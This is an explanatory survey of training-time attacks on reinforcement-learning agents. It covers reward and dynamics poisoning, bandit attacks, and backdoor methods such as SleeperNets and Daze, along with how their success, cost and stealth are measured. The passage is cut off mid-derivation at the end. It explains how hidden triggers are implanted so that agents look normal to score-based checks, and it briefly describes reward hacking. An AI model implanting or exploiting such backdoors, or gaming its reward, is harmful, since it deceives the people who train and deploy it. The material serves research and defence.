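# Training-time attacks that force a chosen behaviour on a reinforcement-learning agent

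## How a reinforcement learner can be steered during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without worked examples, which actions earn the most reward. Engineers have used it for video games, Go, robots, driverless vehicles and trading. After each action, the program receives a numerical reward, observes the resulting situation, and adjusts its behaviour. It learns only from these rewards and situations, so anyone who can tamper with them during training can change what it learns. Such tampering is called a training-time attack. A constructive attack aims to produce a particular behaviour chosen by the attacker, while a cruder attack only makes the program perform badly.

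### The learning problem

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. As Barto describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the learner receives some representation of the current state at each step and picks an action, and one step later it gets a reward and faces a new state.

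*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an example small enough to work by hand, with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total of all the rewards that follow from it. For a learner that always stays, this is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total from taking action a once and following the policy afterwards. If the learner moves once and then stays for good, it earns 0 now and 10 from the next step on, so Q for moving is 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 10 for staying. The best policy takes the action with the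 highest Q in every state, and here that means staying. In general the best action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. Only the ranking of the Q values matters for behaviour. To reverse this learner's choice, an attacker has to overturn a gap of 1, however large the values themselves are.

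Learners estimate these values in different ways. The learner that Ma and colleagues study uses a fixed batch of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and never acts while it learns. It averages the rewards and counts the transitions to estimate the decision process, then plans by computing the best policy for the estimated process. In the two-state example, four records are enough, one for each pair of state and action. An online learner collects its own records by acting, and it has to explore by trying actions that look inferior in case they turn out better. Many online learners adjust their Q values or their policy directly, without building a model of the environment.

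An attacker can edit a fixed batch of data once, before learning starts. With an online learner, changing the reward at one step affects which actions the learner tries next, and so which data it collects. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) accordingly sorts attacks by whether the learner updates from data that its current policy collects (on-policy), data that some other policy collected (off-policy), or a static dataset alone (offline).

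### Why training is exposed

Suppose someone swaps the rewards in the four records, so that moving appears to earn 1 and staying 0. The learner computes a Q of 10 for moving and 9 for staying, so it moves back and forth forever. It still estimates its own performance as 10, but it earns nothing in the real environment.

The learner has calculated correctly, but the altered records consistently describe a different two-state world, and it has found the best policy for that world. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, a 2022 tutorial, treats this as the general method for an attacker who knows the environment. The attacker simulates another decision process whose best policy is the one they want, and leaves any reasonable learning algorithm to find it. Greater capability therefore does not make a learner safer and, if anything, leads it to settle on the attacker's policy sooner.

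In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, an attacker can write the wanted labels into the training set. The tutorial points out that the same trick works on a program that copies recorded actions, but most reinforcement learners choose their own actions, so the attacker has to influence them through the consequences of those actions. *The Faults in Our π*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) notes that the main protection against poisoned supervised data has been to look for a shift in its distribution. A reinforcement learner's exploration shifts the distribution of its data even without an attack. Many trained agents also keep some randomness in their actions, so an odd action is weak evidence of tampering.

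Experience passes through several places on its way to the learner, and researchers have considered interference at most of them:

- The rewards, either as they arrive or in storage. If a vehicle's reward depends on its distance from a destination by GPS, a false GPS signal is also a false reward.
- The dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions. The rewards may be honest, but the same action now leads somewhere else.
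- The observations. A laser aimed at a camera changes what the learner receives about the state and leaves the state itself alone.
- The stored records. Many deep learners keep a replay memory of past steps and train on random samples from it, so an intruder can insert or edit experiences that the learner will use later.
- The actions. If another action replaces the chosen one on its way to the motors, the learner credits the outcome to the action it chose.
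- Other agents in the same environment, whose behaviour is part of what the learner experiences.
- The software. Demontis and colleagues include attackers who alter the code of the training algorithm, and a simulator from an outside supplier raises a similar worry.

Researchers disagree about how realistic each of these attacks is. In *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks*, Bector, Aradhya and colleagues (2024) argue that tampering efficiently with rewards or observations requires knowledge of the learner's algorithm or policy that outsiders can seldom get, and they favour changing the environment's dynamics from outside. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) consider large recommendation services, where separate components choose the item to show, collect the clicks and update the policy. An intruder at the point where clicks are matched with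 choices would see and control the reward. Both arguments seem right about their own cases, since an intruder can reach the reward much more easily on a website that learns from clicks than in a robot that computes its reward on board.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "white-box". Bector and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has access to any internal aspect of the learner. Demontis and colleagues use the term only when the attacker has full knowledge, and they call attacks with partial knowledge "gray-box", a class between white-box and black-box.

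### Kinds of attack

A training-time attack changes the agent's policy, and the change lasts after the interference ends, whereas a test-time attack affects a trained agent's behaviour without changing its policy. Ma and colleagues give an example of a test-time attack on an agent playing the video game Pong. An attacker alters pixels on the screen, so the agent mistakes the picture for a different state and moves its paddle down instead of up. The agent plays normally again once the pixels are back to normal.

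Destructive attacks aim only to lower the learner's performance, for instance by reversing the sign of every reward. Constructive attacks aim to make the learner adopt a target policy, either in all states or in a chosen set of them. According to the 2022 tutorial, a destructive attack also has a target, which is any policy whose value falls below some threshold. A constructive attack has a narrower target, which usually makes it harder, because the learner must adopt one particular policy rather than any of many bad ones. The target may even be a competent policy for another purpose. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to drive consistently on the left in a country that drives on the right.

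Surveys classify such a case differently. Demontis and colleagues class it as a loss of availability, since the learner never acquires the legitimate policy. Behzadan and Munir, in their 2018 overview, count any forced learning of an incorrect policy as a loss of integrity. Attack counts may therefore not be comparable across surveys.

The tutorial defines a backdoor as a target policy that matches the best policy in every state the best policy ordinarily visits and departs from it, with bad results, only in trigger states. Suppose a sticker can appear on state A of the two-state world. A backdoored learner stays in A and in B, but moves when it meets A with the sticker. Without the sticker, it behaves perfectly and earns full reward, so watching it longer would not reveal the backdoor. The attack therefore has a training phase, which implants the behaviour, and a phase after deployment,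 when somebody presents the trigger. Demontis and colleagues distinguish backdoors from poisoning that affects chosen ordinary states, such as making a car drive badly only at roundabouts. This poisoning needs no trigger, and a test drive that included a roundabout would expose it.

Some papers also use the term "loophole". Bector and colleagues describe attacks that put loopholes and behavioural triggers into a strategy that is only "apparently" optimal. They do not define the word, but in context it means a weakness that somebody can exploit later in a policy that looks sound in normal use. A backdoor is the precise version of this idea, but a paper that mentions loopholes may not test a trigger in its experiments. The experiments by Bector and colleagues are about forcing a target behaviour.

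### Two things that resemble an attack

Engineers often alter rewards during training to help the learner find a good policy sooner, which is called reward shaping. The standard form gives every state s a number φ(s), its potential, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. When the discounted rewards along a path are summed, these additions cancel except for −φ of the starting state, which the learner's actions can't affect. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

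Ma and colleagues ran both shaping and the attack on the two-state example. With the potential set to 10 in each state, shaping changed the reward for staying from 1 to 0 and the reward for moving from 0 to −1. The learner still stayed, and its calculation settled after one round instead of many. The attack also changed each of the four rewards by exactly 1, but it reversed the policy. A change in rewards therefore alters the policy only if it alters the ranking of actions, and its size is a poor guide to whether it will.

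In reward hacking, an agent finds a way to score well on its designer's own reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each item it bins might tip out the bin and start again. This requires no attacker, because the reward reaches the learner intact and the fault lies in its design. In an attack, the reward may be well designed, but the fault arises somewhere between the environment and the learner. Behzadan and Munir similarly distinguish safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep an agent from learning unacceptable behaviour, from security, which assumes an adversary. They point out that a vehicle with a provably safe policy may still crash if someone manipulates its sensors.

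A reinforcement learner cannot always distinguish a fault from an attack, since a broken GPS receiver and a forged signal might produce identical false rewards. The difference matters to whoever defends the system, because only an attacker chooses the errors to suit a goal.

### From teaching to poisoning

The mathematics of steering a learner was first developed for benign purposes. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers an interested party who cares how an agent behaves but cannot command it, such as a teacher with gold stars, parents who want a child home after school, or a firm with discounts to offer. The party may add rewards to states, within a budget, but may not add punishments. The agent then follows the policy that is best for it under the new rewards.

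If the party already knows which policy it wants and what the agent values, it can find the incentives with a linear program, which is easy to solve even at large sizes. Finding the most valuable policy that can be induced within the budget is much harder. Zhang and Parkes proved this problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently, by showing that it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a limited capacity. For agents with unknown preferences, they proposed guessing the preferences, offering incentives, observing the response and discarding the guesses it contradicts. In their experiments, this took few rounds on problems of up to 20 states and 5 actions. In *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) studied the case where the desired policy is fixed in advance, as it is in later attacks.

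Incentives that depend only on the state cannot teach every behaviour. In the two-state world, they cannot produce a learner that always moves, because it would have to find each state more valuable than the other. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) changes the environment's dynamics instead, partly because incentives cannot produce some behaviours. It gives the example of a child learning to ride a bicycle. Sweets make the child try harder but don't help with balance, while training wheels change how the bicycle responds, and the parent can raise them gradually. Zinovi Rabinovich later co-wrote the 2024 paper with Bector, in which the teacher is an attacker and the learner is the victim.

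Ma and colleagues remark that teaching and attacking are mathematically equivalent. This is fair as a statement about the optimisation problem, but it leaves out a difference that matters to the learner. The child in the 2008 paper really gets the sweets, while the learner with swapped records gets a false estimate of the reward for moving and finds no such reward when it acts.

Attacks proper appeared in 2017, five years after the first training-time poisoning of classifiers, which Demontis and colleagues date to 2012. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) targeted a deep Q-network, a learner that estimates Q values with a neural network. Their attacker could make small changes to the game screen before the learner received it, but could not change the score. The attacker altered each new screen so that the learner's own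 estimate of what to do next favoured the attacker's action, and the learner would then train on that mistaken estimate. Behzadan and Munir called the setting black-box because the attacker could not see the network and worked from a replica instead. The attacker did know the reward function and had an estimate of how often the learner refreshed part of its network.

In a test on Pong, the attacker used a target policy trained to lose. The attacked learner's score soon fell below that of an untouched learner and stayed there. In a separate test, more than 70 per cent of the screen changes crafted against one network also worked on a second network trained on the same experience, which is why the attacker could craft them on a replica of the learner's network.

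The experiment is weaker evidence that an attacker can induce a chosen policy than the paper's title suggests. A destructive attack would also make the learner lose at Pong, and the experiment measured the score, not how often the learner took the attacker's preferred action. The disturbance also continued throughout the run, so part of the poor play may have come from misleading screens at the moment of choice, as in a test-time attack. There was no run with clean screens after training to separate this effect from damage to the learned policy. The experiment did establish that someone with access only to the observations could ruin the training of a deep learner.

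Researchers have firmer results for bandit problems, a simpler form of reinforcement learning with a single state. In each round, the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the reward for that arm only. News sites use bandit algorithms to choose articles, and researchers have proposed them for assigning patients to treatments in clinical trials. Jun and colleagues studied an attacker who sees each choice and can change each reward before the learner receives it, but doesn't know the arms' true average rewards. They proved that such an attacker can make two popular algorithms choose an inferior target arm in nearly every round. As the number of rounds grows, the share in which the learner picks another arm approaches zero, while the total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically.

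The attack needs little interference because the attacker lowers the rewards of the other arms and leaves the target arm alone. A good bandit algorithm quickly learns to avoid arms that seem to give low rewards, so the attacker rarely has to intervene. Raising the target arm's reward would take far more interference, since the attacker would have to do it in nearly every round.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that even algorithms designed for adversarial rewards can be steered. If an algorithm's average shortfall against the best single arm shrinks to zero even when an adversary sets the rewards, an attacker can make it choose a target arm in almost every round, while the average change to the rewards per round becomes negligible. The algorithm's guarantee limits its shortfall but doesn't restrict which arm it chooses, which is what the attacker wants to control.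 The paper leaves defence against this kind of attack as an open problem.

Bandits have no sequence of states, so an action does not affect which choices come later. In 2019, Ma and colleagues extended poisoning attacks to full decision processes with the first policy poisoning of batch learners. TrojDRL, an early backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learners, appeared the same year.

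## How the attacker's goal, cost and success are defined and measured

Policy poisoning and backdoor attacks have different goals. Researchers define each goal with a formula, and most of the numbers they report are estimates of quantities in those formulas.

### A target policy that wins by a margin

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, give the policy poisoner's goal a precise form. Write M̂ for the environment after the attacker has altered it, π† for the target policy and ρ(π, M̂) for the score of a policy π there. The score is the policy's average reward per step or, for a learner that discounts, its discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ. The attack succeeds if

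ρ(π†, M̂) ≥ ρ(π, M̂) + ε for every other policy π

The margin ε rules out ties, which a learner could break either way. It also helps a learner with noisy experience settle on the target. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check the condition against the policies that differ from the target in a single state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 80 such policies, out of about 95 trillion deterministic policies in total.

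In the two-state world from the previous section, staying earns 1, moving earns 0 and γ is 0.9. Suppose the target policy is always to move, and the learner is equally likely to start in either state. After the attacker swaps the rewards, the target policy scores 1. A policy that stays in A and moves in B scores 0.05, because it earns a reward only on its first step, and only when it starts in B. The margin is therefore 0.95. If a margin of 0.19 is enough, the attacker could change each reward by 0.6 instead of 1, so that moving earns 0.6 and staying earns 0.4.

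A margin between scores gives little weight to rarely visited states. If a learner that disobeys in some state spends only 1 per cent of its (discounted) time there, its action values in that state must differ by 100ε to produce a margin of ε. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, set the margin state by state instead:

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a

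By this definition, the swapped two-state world has a margin of 1, the gap between its two Q values. The condition applies only to states that the target policy visits, so it doesn't restrict what the learner does if it accidentally reaches another state.

### Counting the changes

Rakhsha and colleagues measure cost by first pricing the changes to each pair of state and action:

c(s, a) = C_r · |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| + C_p · Σ |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)|

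Here R and P are the original rewards and transition probabilities, and the hats mark the altered ones. Shifting 0.1 of probability from one next state to another counts as 0.2, because one probability falls by 0.1 and another rises by 0.1. The weights C_r and C_p set how heavily changes to rewards and transitions count. There is no natural way to compare the two kinds of change, so the researcher has to choose the relative weights. Letting either weight go to infinity forbids that kind of change.

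A norm then combines the individual prices into one number:

cost = (Σ c(s, a)^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the total cost is the sum of the individual costs, and as p grows it approaches the largest of them. If C_r is 1, swapping the rewards in the two-state world costs 4 at p = 1, 2 at p = 2 and 1 in the limit, so a reported cost is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives p.

An online learner may never settle on a fixed policy, so Rakhsha and colleagues track it over T steps. Average mismatch is the share of steps on which the learner's action differs from the target policy's:

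AvgMiss(T) = (1/T) · Σ 1[a_t ≠ π†(s_t)]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Average cost applies the same norm to the prices c_t that the attacker pays at each step, and divides by T:

AvgCost(T) = (1/T) · (Σ c_t^p)^(1/p)

Rakhsha and colleagues consider the largest single change the natural measure of cost for an offline attack and the running sum the natural one online. Which of two attacks has the lower cost can depend on this choice. For example, another attack achieves the same margin as the swap, 0.95, by leaving the reward for moving at 0 and cutting the reward for staying from 1 to −1. Offline, the swap has a cost of 1 and the other attack a cost of 2, since these are their largest changes. Online, the swap adds a cost of 1 on every step, because it also changes the reward for the action the learner now takes. The other attack adds a cost of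 2 only when the learner stays. If the learner stays on 50 steps out of 1,000, the average mismatch is 0.05 and the other attack's average cost (with p = 1) is 0.1. Both averages shrink as the learner explores less.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues define an attack's cost as the sum of the absolute reward changes over all steps of T episodes. They call an environment attackable if the attacker can make any learner whose average regret (its shortfall against the best policy) tends to zero follow the target in nearly all episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. For instance, the cost might be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the cost per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Because this definition describes only the long run, an attack can meet it and still need an impractically large total change in rewards before the learner follows the target.

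Average mismatch also doesn't show where the mismatches occur. A car that matches the target policy on 95 per cent of steps may depart from it at the one junction the attacker cared about. The measure covers only the period when the attacker is interfering, so it can't show what happens if the learner keeps training on unaltered rewards.

### Following a path through a grid

Bector and colleagues needed measures for an attacker who sees only the learner's behaviour. Their learner crosses a grid whose cells have different altitudes, which affect how likely each move is to work, and the attacker raises or lowers cells. The target behaviour is a path three times as long as the shortest one. With N target states, each with a target action a*, they define:

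accuracy = (1/N) · (number of target states where a* is the learner's most probable action)

soft accuracy = (1/N) · Σ π(a* | s)

If the learner favours the target action in eight of ten target states, its accuracy is 0.8. If it gives the target action a probability of 0.6 in those eight states and 0.2 in the other two, its soft accuracy is (8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.52. A second learner with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.2 has the same accuracy but a soft accuracy of 0.8.

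Neither number is the chance that the learner follows the whole path. Even if every move works, the first learner takes all ten target actions with probability 0.6⁸ × 0.2², or about once in 1,500 attempts. A learner that always took the most probable action would never complete the path, because that action is wrong in two places. An accuracy of 0.8 may therefore mean that the attack has failed when the target is a path. Bector and colleagues end an attack early only when accuracy reaches 1.

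Their effort measure is the average change in altitude over the M cells of the grid since the previous attack step:

effort = (1/M) · Σ |h_i − h_(i−1)|

Here h_i is a cell's altitude after attack step i. On a grid of 100 cells, raising one cell by 1 gives an effort of 0.01. Fifteen small changes in the same direction can add up to a very different landscape, even though each step's effort is low. Effort is measured in altitude, so comparing it with effort measured in rewards or probabilities requires knowing how altitude affects movement.

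Earlier work in the same grid used a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate, to measure how far the learner's current behaviour in the altered environment is from the target behaviour in the original one. Bector and colleagues object that this number can't properly distinguish high accuracy at medium effort from medium accuracy at low effort. This is a good reason to report accuracy and effort separately, along with the computing time per attack step, which they also measure.

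### A hidden action and an ordinary score

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, write the backdoor goal as a pair of objectives. Let δ(s) be state s with the trigger added, a⁺ the target action, π⁺ the attacked learner's policy, and π the policy that the same algorithm learns when nobody interferes. The attacker tries to

maximise the average over states of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))

minimise the average over states of |V(s; π⁺) − V(s; π)|

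Both values V refer to the original environment. The target action is the same in every situation, so a learner that responds to the trigger takes that action even when it is disastrous. Rathbun and colleagues connect this goal to policy poisoning by constructing an altered decision process whose best policy achieves both objectives.

The attack success rate estimates the first objective, but papers calculate the rate differently. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues record a normal episode, add the trigger to every observation and average the probability of the target action. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) counts target actions during episodes in which the trigger appears live. *TrojanTO* (2025) tests a single triggered step in each of 100 episodes. An agent that takes the target action at first, but stops once those actions lead it into an unfamiliar situation, could score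 100 per cent on recorded observations and much less in live episodes.

When actions are continuous, such as a wheel speed, an exact match is unrealistic, so researchers count any action within a set tolerance of the target as a success. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires every component of the action to be within 0.2 of the target. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) allows a distance of 0.1 for one walking robot and 0.05 for the other tasks. An action that misses by 0.15 would therefore count as a success only in the first paper. None of these success rates is reduced by how often an unattacked agent would have chosen the target action anyway.

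A success rate also doesn't measure harm. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* reports the drop in return under the trigger as a separate figure. In the game Lunar Lander, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that forcing an agent to keep firing its main engine lowered its average score from 244 to −883, far below the −175 of an agent acting at random. In a game where standing still does no damage, an attack that forces the agent to stand still might succeed every time without lowering the agent's score.

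For the second objective, researchers measure benign return, the average total reward from the starting states when no trigger is present:

benign return = average over starting states s₀ of V(s₀; π⁺)

They often rescale it. *SleeperNets* divides by the return of an unattacked agent and caps the result at 100 per cent. *Angel or Demon* uses

(return − B_l) / (B_u − B_l), kept between 0 and 1

where B_l is the return of a random policy and B_u a target performance for the task. Suppose an unattacked agent earns 200, a random one 100 and the attacked one 180. The ratio is 90 per cent. The rescaled score, with B_u at 200, is 0.8. A plain ratio also goes wrong when returns are negative, since a return of −50 against a normal −45 comes out at 111 per cent.

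The measure also differs from the objective in how it handles improvements. The objective penalises any difference in value, including an improvement, while a higher return counts as better in a results table. On the game Frogger, agents attacked with Daze, the method in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, averaged a return of 480, against 380 for unattacked agents. Returns varied widely between runs, but a defender who knew the normal score might find such a result odd.

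Safe reinforcement learning needs a different measure because it tracks safety costs separately from reward and limits them. *PNAct* (2025) therefore tests whether the agent exceeds the safety limit when the trigger is present and stays within it otherwise. Its measures of effectiveness and stealth are yes-or-no, so they don't show by how much an agent passed or failed.

### What a low poisoning rate and a normal score can hide

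The poisoning rate, usually written β, is the fraction of training steps that the attacker alters. In the backdoor papers by Rathbun and colleagues, it is specifically the fraction of steps on which the trigger appears. Even at a rate of 0.3 per cent, an agent that trains for 15 million steps on the game Q\*bert encounters the trigger about 45,000 times.

The rate does not measure the size of the changes. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier attacks at that rate inserted rewards ranging from about −5 to +6 into Q\*bert, where the game's own rewards lie between 0 and 1. A check for values outside the normal range would catch the inserted rewards, and many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range. *SleeperNets* acknowledges that its reward changes can grow without limit in some environments.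 The cost norm of Rakhsha and colleagues would measure the size of such changes, but backdoor papers seldom report a cost norm.

The trigger rate can also leave out some of the altered steps. Daze has a trigger rate of 1 per cent on the simulated robot Half Cheetah, but the simulator also replaces the learner's actions with random ones on another 2 per cent of steps, so the attack alters 3 per cent in total. Rathbun and colleagues report both figures in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*.

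A normal benign return shows only that someone watching the score would not notice the attack. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* calls an attack with matching returns nearly undetectable at test time until the trigger appears, but a defender may be able to examine more than the score. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues examined the sharpness of the loss landscape, meaning how abruptly a network's training error changes when its weights shift slightly. During training, sharpness varied across a range more than seven times as wide in backdoored agents as in normal ones. To use this as a warning sign, a defender would need access to the network and a baseline from clean training, which a buyer of a finished agent may lack.

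### What the attacker can read and write

Success also depends on what the attacker can observe, what they can corrupt and when they act. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) sorts earlier attacks by whether they corrupt rewards, actions, transitions or a stored batch.

Rathbun and colleagues call an attack within an episode "inner-loop". The attacker must decide at each step whether to interfere, without knowing how the episode will turn out. In an "outer-loop" attack, the attacker edits the complete record after the episode ends and before the learner trains on it. The complete record lets the attacker estimate each state's value and choose the changes accordingly.

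The table compares these assumptions. BadRL is a backdoor attack that builds on TrojDRL by choosing the states where the target action does the most harm. Q-Incept is the attack in the *Adversarial Inception* paper.

| Attack | What the attacker reads | What the attacker writes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues, offline | Original rewards and transitions | Rewards and transitions | Before the learner plans |
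| Rakhsha and colleagues, online | The same, plus each state and action | Reward and next state | During an episode |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, white-box | The environment, plus each state, action and reward | Rewards | During an episode |
| Bector and colleagues | The environment's dynamics and the learner's visible actions | Dynamics | Between periods of observation |
| TrojDRL | States, actions and rewards | Observations and rewards, optionally actions | During an episode |
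| BadRL | The same, plus the full decision process | Observations and rewards, optionally actions | During an episode |
| SleeperNets | Complete episodes | Stored observations and rewards | After an episode |
| Q-Incept | Complete episodes | Stored observations, actions and rewards | After an episode |
| Daze | Simulator states and the learner's actions, but no rewards | Observations and transitions | During an episode |

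The labels "white-box" and "black-box" don't capture these differences. Bector and colleagues list the attack by Rakhsha and colleagues as white-box, although that attacker knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm or parameters. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an attacker white-box if it knows the environment and black-box if it has to estimate the environment.

Researchers also disagree, even within one group, about whether editing after the episode requires more access. *SleeperNets* treats the two kinds of attack as requiring equal access, since its attacker has already broken into the training machine. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* argues that editing stored episodes often requires malware that can reach the machine's memory. Each position holds for the attacker that the paper assumes. An intruder on the machine can wait for the episode to end with little extra effort,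 but the supplier of a simulator never sees the stored record.

These assumptions can greatly change an attack's measured success. SleeperNets had a success rate of 0 per cent on Frogger in *Adversarial Inception*, which required every attack to keep rewards within the range already observed, but 100 per cent in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, which used the same game, target action and poisoning rate without that limit. The learner's training method also affects success. In *Angel or Demon*, the success rate of backdoor attacks on robot-control tasks rose from 0.178 to 0.326 when the retraining that implanted the backdoor included sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique favouring network weights that still perform well when slightly changed.

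Ranking attacks by success rate therefore makes sense only when they have the same access, reward limits and learner. In their 2026 paper, Rathbun and colleagues compared Daze with attacks that can read and change rewards. They tuned each method to perform as well as possible but still declined to call the comparison "perfectly fair".

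## Attackers who know the environment and change its rewards or dynamics

An attacker who knows enough about the environment can calculate in advance which changes to its rewards or dynamics will succeed and how large they must be. Researchers have used this case to prove which target policies an attacker can impose, how much interference each policy requires, and when no attack can work.

### Rewriting the rewards in a dataset

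Ma and colleagues studied the learner from the two-state example, which estimates an environment from recorded data and then computes the best policy for that estimate. The attacker can read the whole dataset and knows how the learner makes its estimates. The attacker may change any recorded reward by any amount but leaves the recorded states and actions alone. The goal is to make the learner adopt the target policy at the lowest attack cost.

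At first this looks like a hard problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker chooses rewards, the learner then looks for its own best policy, and the answer has to be the target. Two features of the learner remove the difficulty. Its estimate of a reward is an average of recorded rewards, so the estimate is linear in the attacker's changes. The Bellman equation contains a maximum over next actions, which isn't linear, but the attacker already knows which action has to come out on top. They can therefore write the target action π†(s′) in place of the maximum:

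Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π†(s′))

Here R̂ is the reward that the learner estimates from the altered records. The one remaining condition is that the target action's Q value exceeds that of every other action by at least ε in each state, which is also linear. Because the conditions are linear and the attacker minimises a norm of the changes, the problem is convex, so a solution that no small adjustment can improve is the best overall. Standard software can find it. The margin ε is also needed because, if the target action only had to be strictly better, the attacker could always reduce the changes a little further and there would be no smallest attack.

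A successful attack also exists for every target policy. When the transitions are fixed, each table of Q values corresponds to exactly one set of rewards. The attacker can therefore choose any table in which the target actions have the highest values, then rearrange the Bellman equation to find the rewards that produce it. In the two-state world, a table with 1 for moving and 0 for staying requires a reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for moving and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for staying. These rewards make the learner move forever, although swapping the original rewards achieves the same margin with a smaller change.

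Ma and colleagues also proved limits on the cheapest attack:

½ · (1 − γ) · G · n^(1/p) ≤ cost ≤ ½ · (1 + γ) · G · T^(1/p)

G is the largest gap the attacker has to overcome in any state, where the gap is the amount by which the best other action originally beats the target action, plus ε. T is the number of records, and n is the number of records for the rarest pair of state and action. In the two-state example with a margin of 1, G is 2, T is 4 and n is 1. At p = 2, the limits are 0.1 and 3.8, and the actual change is 2. The range is wide, but an attacker can calculate it from the clean data alone. The upper limit on the total change (p = 1) grows in proportion to the number of records, while the limit on the largest single change stays the same.

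The attack succeeded in three larger experiments. In the first, a learner crosses a grid in which entering some cells carries a penalty of 10 and entering others a penalty of 1. It originally takes a longer route to avoid the high-penalty cells, and the target path goes through them. In the second, the learner prefers a nearby goal with a reward of 1 to a distant goal with a reward of 2, and the attacker wants it to go to the distant one. In the third, a simulated vehicle learns from 400 recorded steps to drive to a particular point, and the attacker wants it to stop one unit away. The table compares the size of the changes with that of all the original rewards under the same norm.

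| Task | Change at p = 2 | Change at p = 1 | Rewards altered at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with expensive cells | 2.64, against 21.61 | 3.27, against 105 | 1 |
| Grid with two goals | 0.38, against 11.09 | 1.05, against 121 | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73, against 112.94 | 5.44, against 2,088.57 | 10 of 400 |

Minimising the total change (p = 1) tends to concentrate it in a few records. In the first grid, the attack altered only one reward, adding 3.27 for one action at the goal. The learner stays at the goal once it arrives and normally earns nothing more there, but now it could collect the added reward repeatedly. This made it worth taking two penalties of 10 to arrive sooner. Someone who inspected only the records along the new path would find nothing wrong, but a check that every reward after arrival is zero would expose the attack at once. The attack is therefore less subtle than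 the ratio of 3.27 to 105 suggests.

The attacker's choice of target is also limited in the vehicle example. The controller always computes the force as a linear function of position and speed, so the attacker can't make it follow an arbitrary rule. The target rule must also be optimal for some loss function of the kind the learner uses. Ma and colleagues solved a stricter, convex version of the attack problem, so an attack that needs even smaller changes may exist.

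### Why one-state deviations are enough

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker change the environment's dynamics as well as its rewards. The conference paper treats the two kinds of change separately, while the extended version combines them. The previous section's definitions of cost and mismatch come from the extended version.

The attacker only has to compare the target policy with the policies that differ from it in a single state. In Rakhsha and colleagues' example, a chain with four states and two actions, this cuts the number of comparisons from 15 to four.

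The proof starts from a known identity for the difference in score between two policies:

ρ(π) − ρ(π′) = Σ μ′(s) · [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π′(s))]

The Q values are those of π, and μ′(s) is the share of time π′ spends in state s. If the two policies differ in only one state, every other term in the sum is zero, so π scores higher exactly when its action in that state has the higher Q value. If a target policy scores higher than every policy that differs from it in only one state, its action must have the highest Q value in every state, which makes it the best policy overall.

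The target policy still beats policies that differ from it in several states by at least ε. For example, a policy might differ from the target in three states. Because this policy isn't the best one, switching to the target's action in at least one of those states doesn't lower its score. A second such switch leaves a policy that differs from the target in only one state and scores at least as high as the original. The target beats that policy by at least ε, so it beats the original by at least ε too.

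The argument requires an ergodic environment, which here means that every policy spends some of its time in every state. Otherwise a policy could differ from the target only in a state it never reaches, and both would score the same.

### What the cost depends on

The same identity gives the price of an attack on rewards alone. For each state s and each action a other than the target's, the attacker has to lower the action's value by

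χ(s, a) = [ρ(neighbour) − ρ(target) + ε] / μ(s)

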